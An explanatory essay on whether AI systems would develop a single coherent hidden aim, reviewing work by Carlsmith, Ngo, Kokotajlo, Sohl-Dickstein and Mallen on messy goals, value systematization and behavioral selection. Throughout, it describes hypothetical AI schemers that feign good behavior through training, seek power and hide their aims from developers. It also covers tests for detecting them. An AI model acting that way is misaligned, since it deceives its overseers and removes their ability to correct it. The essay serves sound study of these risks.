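People who worry about scheming often picture a mind with one part that holds its goals and another that works out how to achieve them. If training changed the goals, the other part would pursue the new ones just as skillfully. In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, part of his 2023 report on scheming, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such a mind clean. In a messy mind, the pursuit of goals emerges from many local heuristics, impulses and desires, and its goals are hard to separate from its skills and beliefs.

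Carlsmith suspects that humans are somewhere in between. A person can work out how to do almost any task, including one she has never done before. But she may also not want a cookie until she walks past the jar, and then grab one on impulse. Impulses and habits can also be useful. A bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts might mislead him about cryptocurrency. Carlsmith thinks even somewhat superhuman AI systems will plausibly stay messy to some extent, because any mind with limited resources benefits from shortcuts in familiar situations.

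Messiness could make scheming harder. In Carlsmith's example, Bob loves animals and works on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the same work. Bob is as strong and intelligent as Fred but will probably do the job worse, because he is horrified by it and handles the animals too gently. An AI system whose skills and values were mixed in the same way might do badly at tasks it performed only as a means to power. A schemer also has to be ready to abandon its good behavior, so Carlsmith tentatively thinks that scheming requires a cleaner mind than ordinary helpfulness does. But spies work for years in governments they despise, so some people's minds are clean enough to scheme.

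Carlsmith also points out that messy minds, such as those of humans, can be dangerous. For example, a politician as inconsistent as Ruth can still start a war.

### Can many values become one?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, proposes a process by which reflection could make a mind more coherent. An agent systematizes its values when it comes to treat them as special cases of a simpler and broader value. Ngo compares this to scientific theories such as Darwin's, which explained many separate facts about animals as results of one process.

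An agent that systematizes has to trade off simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's word for keeping the values it already has. His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, a goal that accounts for many of those intuitions and overrides others. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its results, and start lying whenever it is useful.

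An AI system might change in a similar way. If training had taught it to value curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources, it might come to see all of these as ways of gaining power over the world. It might instead combine human morality and cooperation with other AI systems into benevolence toward everyone. Ngo therefore doesn't think systematizing is always bad, but he worries that developers would find it hard to predict or detect.

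One commenter on Ngo's essay asked why an agent that cared about several things would replace them with a single value that summarized them, when it could use the summary as a shortcut and keep checking it against the things it cared about. Ngo replied that separate values are often too vague to settle conflicts between them, which gives an agent a reason to revise them. But as another commenter noted, an agent can also settle a conflict by making an exception for that case, which would add a rule and make its values less simple.

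Another commenter doubted Ngo's main example, writing that many self-described hardcore utilitarians seem to have a somewhat confused verbal part that fights with their other parts and sometimes suppresses them. If he is right, some people who seem to have unified their values have only professed a unified value. Ethics professors give his doubt some support, since they know the arguments for demanding moral views better than most people but behave much like their colleagues. But it doesn't apply to everyone. Zell Kravinsky gave away a fortune and a kidney based on something close to utilitarian arithmetic.

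Ngo himself warns against relying too much on human morality as a guide, since people rarely feel any need to systematize other preferences, such as their tastes in food. He also thinks early advanced AI systems may systematize their values less than people do, because brains have less capacity and learn from less data than artificial networks, and so need simplicity more.

### Goals that depend on the circumstances

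Kokotajlo expects an AI's goals to be less tidy than a single value. His forecast concerns Agent-3, an imagined AI system that can do the work of a human research engineer, and he compares it to an employee who thinks of himself as an altruist. The employee's internally represented goals are the ones he tells himself he is working for. His behavioral goals are the ones that best predict what he does, and his externally presented goals are the ones he describes to other people. The employee may be honest and still have behavioral goals that differ from the goals he describes.

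Kokotajlo thinks a person with ideals often rules out options that clearly violate them, then picks whichever remaining option brings the most happiness, status, wealth or power. Most people seem to choose this way.

He also describes what can happen when an employee's rewards conflict with his ideals. The employee may quietly drop an ideal, or keep it but change what it means. He may learn not to think about whether his work serves the cause, much as meat-eaters avoid connecting a meal with an animal. Or his beliefs may change, as when a young engineer who thinks the military is unethical gets a lucrative offer from a defense contractor and starts to see the military more favorably. Training could distort an AI system's goals in the same ways. If developers told a system to be honest but rewarded it mainly for finishing tasks, it might learn a looser idea of honesty.

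An agent with several goals can combine them in a weighted compromise, pursuing them all at once and trading them off, like someone who gives a tenth of her income to charity and spends the rest on her family. In an if-else compromise, it switches between them, like a careerist who never thinks about humanity until he sees a child drowning in a pond. A company that weighed disaster relief against profit would set aside some money for future disasters, while one with an if-else compromise might help generously when a flood hit its own town but not prepare for the next one.

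Kokotajlo and his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in an accurate account of Agent-3's behavior. The figures add up to more than 100 percent because several goals could feature prominently at once.

| Goal or combination | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company's written rules specify | 25% | 5% | 40% |
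| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward itself | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went with reward in training, or generally useful things such as power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals, such as ones reached by moral reasoning | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| If-else compromise | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Weighted compromise | 40% | 90% | 80% |

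All three describe themselves as extremely uncertain, and the table shows how much they disagree, but they all think an if-else compromise is very likely. The human evidence somewhat supports this, since people often act on a commitment in one setting and neglect it in another.

A small experiment that Kokotajlo describes shows how training can produce such a goal. Researchers trained a tiny neural network to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the network went past it to the corner. It had learned something like "go to the corner, and once there, go to the cheese". In the original mazes, nobody could have distinguished this from a goal of finding the cheese.

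If an AI system has different goals in different circumstances, it is less likely to have one hidden aim behind everything it does. But it could still surprise its developers without hiding anything, because the circumstances that bring out a harmful goal might never occur in testing.

### Do more capable systems become more coherent?

In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that a superintelligent system probably would not pursue one fixed goal relentlessly, although many fears about AI rest on the assumption that it would. He noted that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet their goals are inconsistent and change over time, and they often sabotage themselves. He called them a "hot mess" and suggested that greater intelligence tends to make behavior less coherent.

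To test this, he asked acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning to rank 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five people ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well a single, consistent set of goals explained their behavior. Within each category, the entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent.

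This was a survey of opinions, and the raters often disagreed about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that a clever animal may look incoherent only because we can't follow its plans. An agent can also become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. If its ability rose from 10 to 100 while the share it used coherently fell from 80 to 40 percent, its effective ability would rise from 8 to 40.

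*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2026) measured the behavior of AI models directly. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025, on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. It divided the models' errors into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next, and called variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

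Suppose a model tries ten times to fix a bug, and its code passes the test six times. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.6 and the error is 0.4. Bias contributes (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 to the error, and variance contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Error-incoherence is 0.24 / 0.40, or 60 percent. If the code had failed all ten times in the same way, error-incoherence would have been zero.

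Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. This held even among attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

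The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that this measure has little to do with what people usually mean by coherence. A model that almost never failed would count as highly incoherent if its rare failures were random, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. The bug example has the same problem, because on a single test error-incoherence equals the share of attempts that pass, so it rises as the model gets better at the task. The post also argues that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. One of the paper's researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for AI safety.

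Another weakness is that an agent can get inconsistent results while pursuing one goal. A smoker who quits on her twelfth attempt had the same goal throughout. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with known right answers, for which they believe training rewarded roughly what developers wanted. They worry that if training rewarded the wrong thing, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improved. So the experiments are fairly good evidence that models become less predictable over long tasks, but weak evidence about whether a more capable system would have a hidden aim.

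### Could an AI unify goals that people keep apart?

Sohl-Dickstein allowed that a sufficiently intelligent system might examine its own behavior and make it more coherent. Alex Mallen (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, mostly sets that possibility aside and predicts an AI system's motives from what training rewards. In his model, a motive gains influence if it leads to behavior that training reinforces. A system that wanted reward would do well in training, and so would a schemer, because it would have to get through training to reach its real goal. A "kludge" of narrow motives could do just as well, and it would resemble a person moved by drives.

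Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Mallen published the model, praised it but said it left out reflection, which he expects to be one of the main influences on the motives of powerful AI systems. Mallen had already written that long reasoning might give AI systems preferences unrelated to what training selected, and he has since agreed that reflection might be the dominant influence. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* similarly warns that models that start out safe may become unsafe as their values change through reflection.

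They agree that reflection could change an AI system's goals, but it wouldn't necessarily unify them. In people, reflection seems mostly to prune goals, because it removes only the contradictions they notice. But many copies of an AI system could share one memory, as Kokotajlo imagines for Agent-3, and search it for conflicts between what they do in different settings. They might also have a reason to resolve those conflicts, since Kokotajlo notes that an agent with different goals in different settings can often advance all of them further by weighing them together. For example, an activist who never thinks about her cause at the office may miss an easy chance to help it there.

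An AI system might also be able to change its own motives in ways that people can't. Leo can't remove his craving for cigarettes by deciding that he would be better off without it. Ngo suggests that a model could work out which new values would best fit its old ones and act so that further training made the new values permanent.

Other differences make a unified aim less likely. A model that begins each conversation with no memory of the others has no occasion to compare what it did in them. Developers may also retrain a model whose behavior changes. Carlsmith also notes, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, that models learn human concepts such as honesty very early, from human writing, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. If they do, models might also pick up the human habit of professing aims without acting on them.

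People like Kravinsky, who organize much of their conduct around one aim, are rare. That is less reassuring for AI, because a company can run many copies of one model. In Kokotajlo's scenario, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 work at once, and if the model had a single governing aim, every copy would start with it. On the other hand, Kravinsky talked about his aim in interviews, while a schemer would have to act on its aim without ever revealing it in anything it said. Few people apart from spies have managed that for long.

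Developers can run a version of the cost test on their models. In what Mallen calls an honest test, they convincingly promise a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that only wants reward should accept, while a schemer should refuse because accepting would prompt developers to retrain it. But a well-behaved model would refuse too. To tell them apart, developers would have to see what the model did when it thought nobody could find out, as Batson did with his coin, though a capable model might suspect it was being tested.
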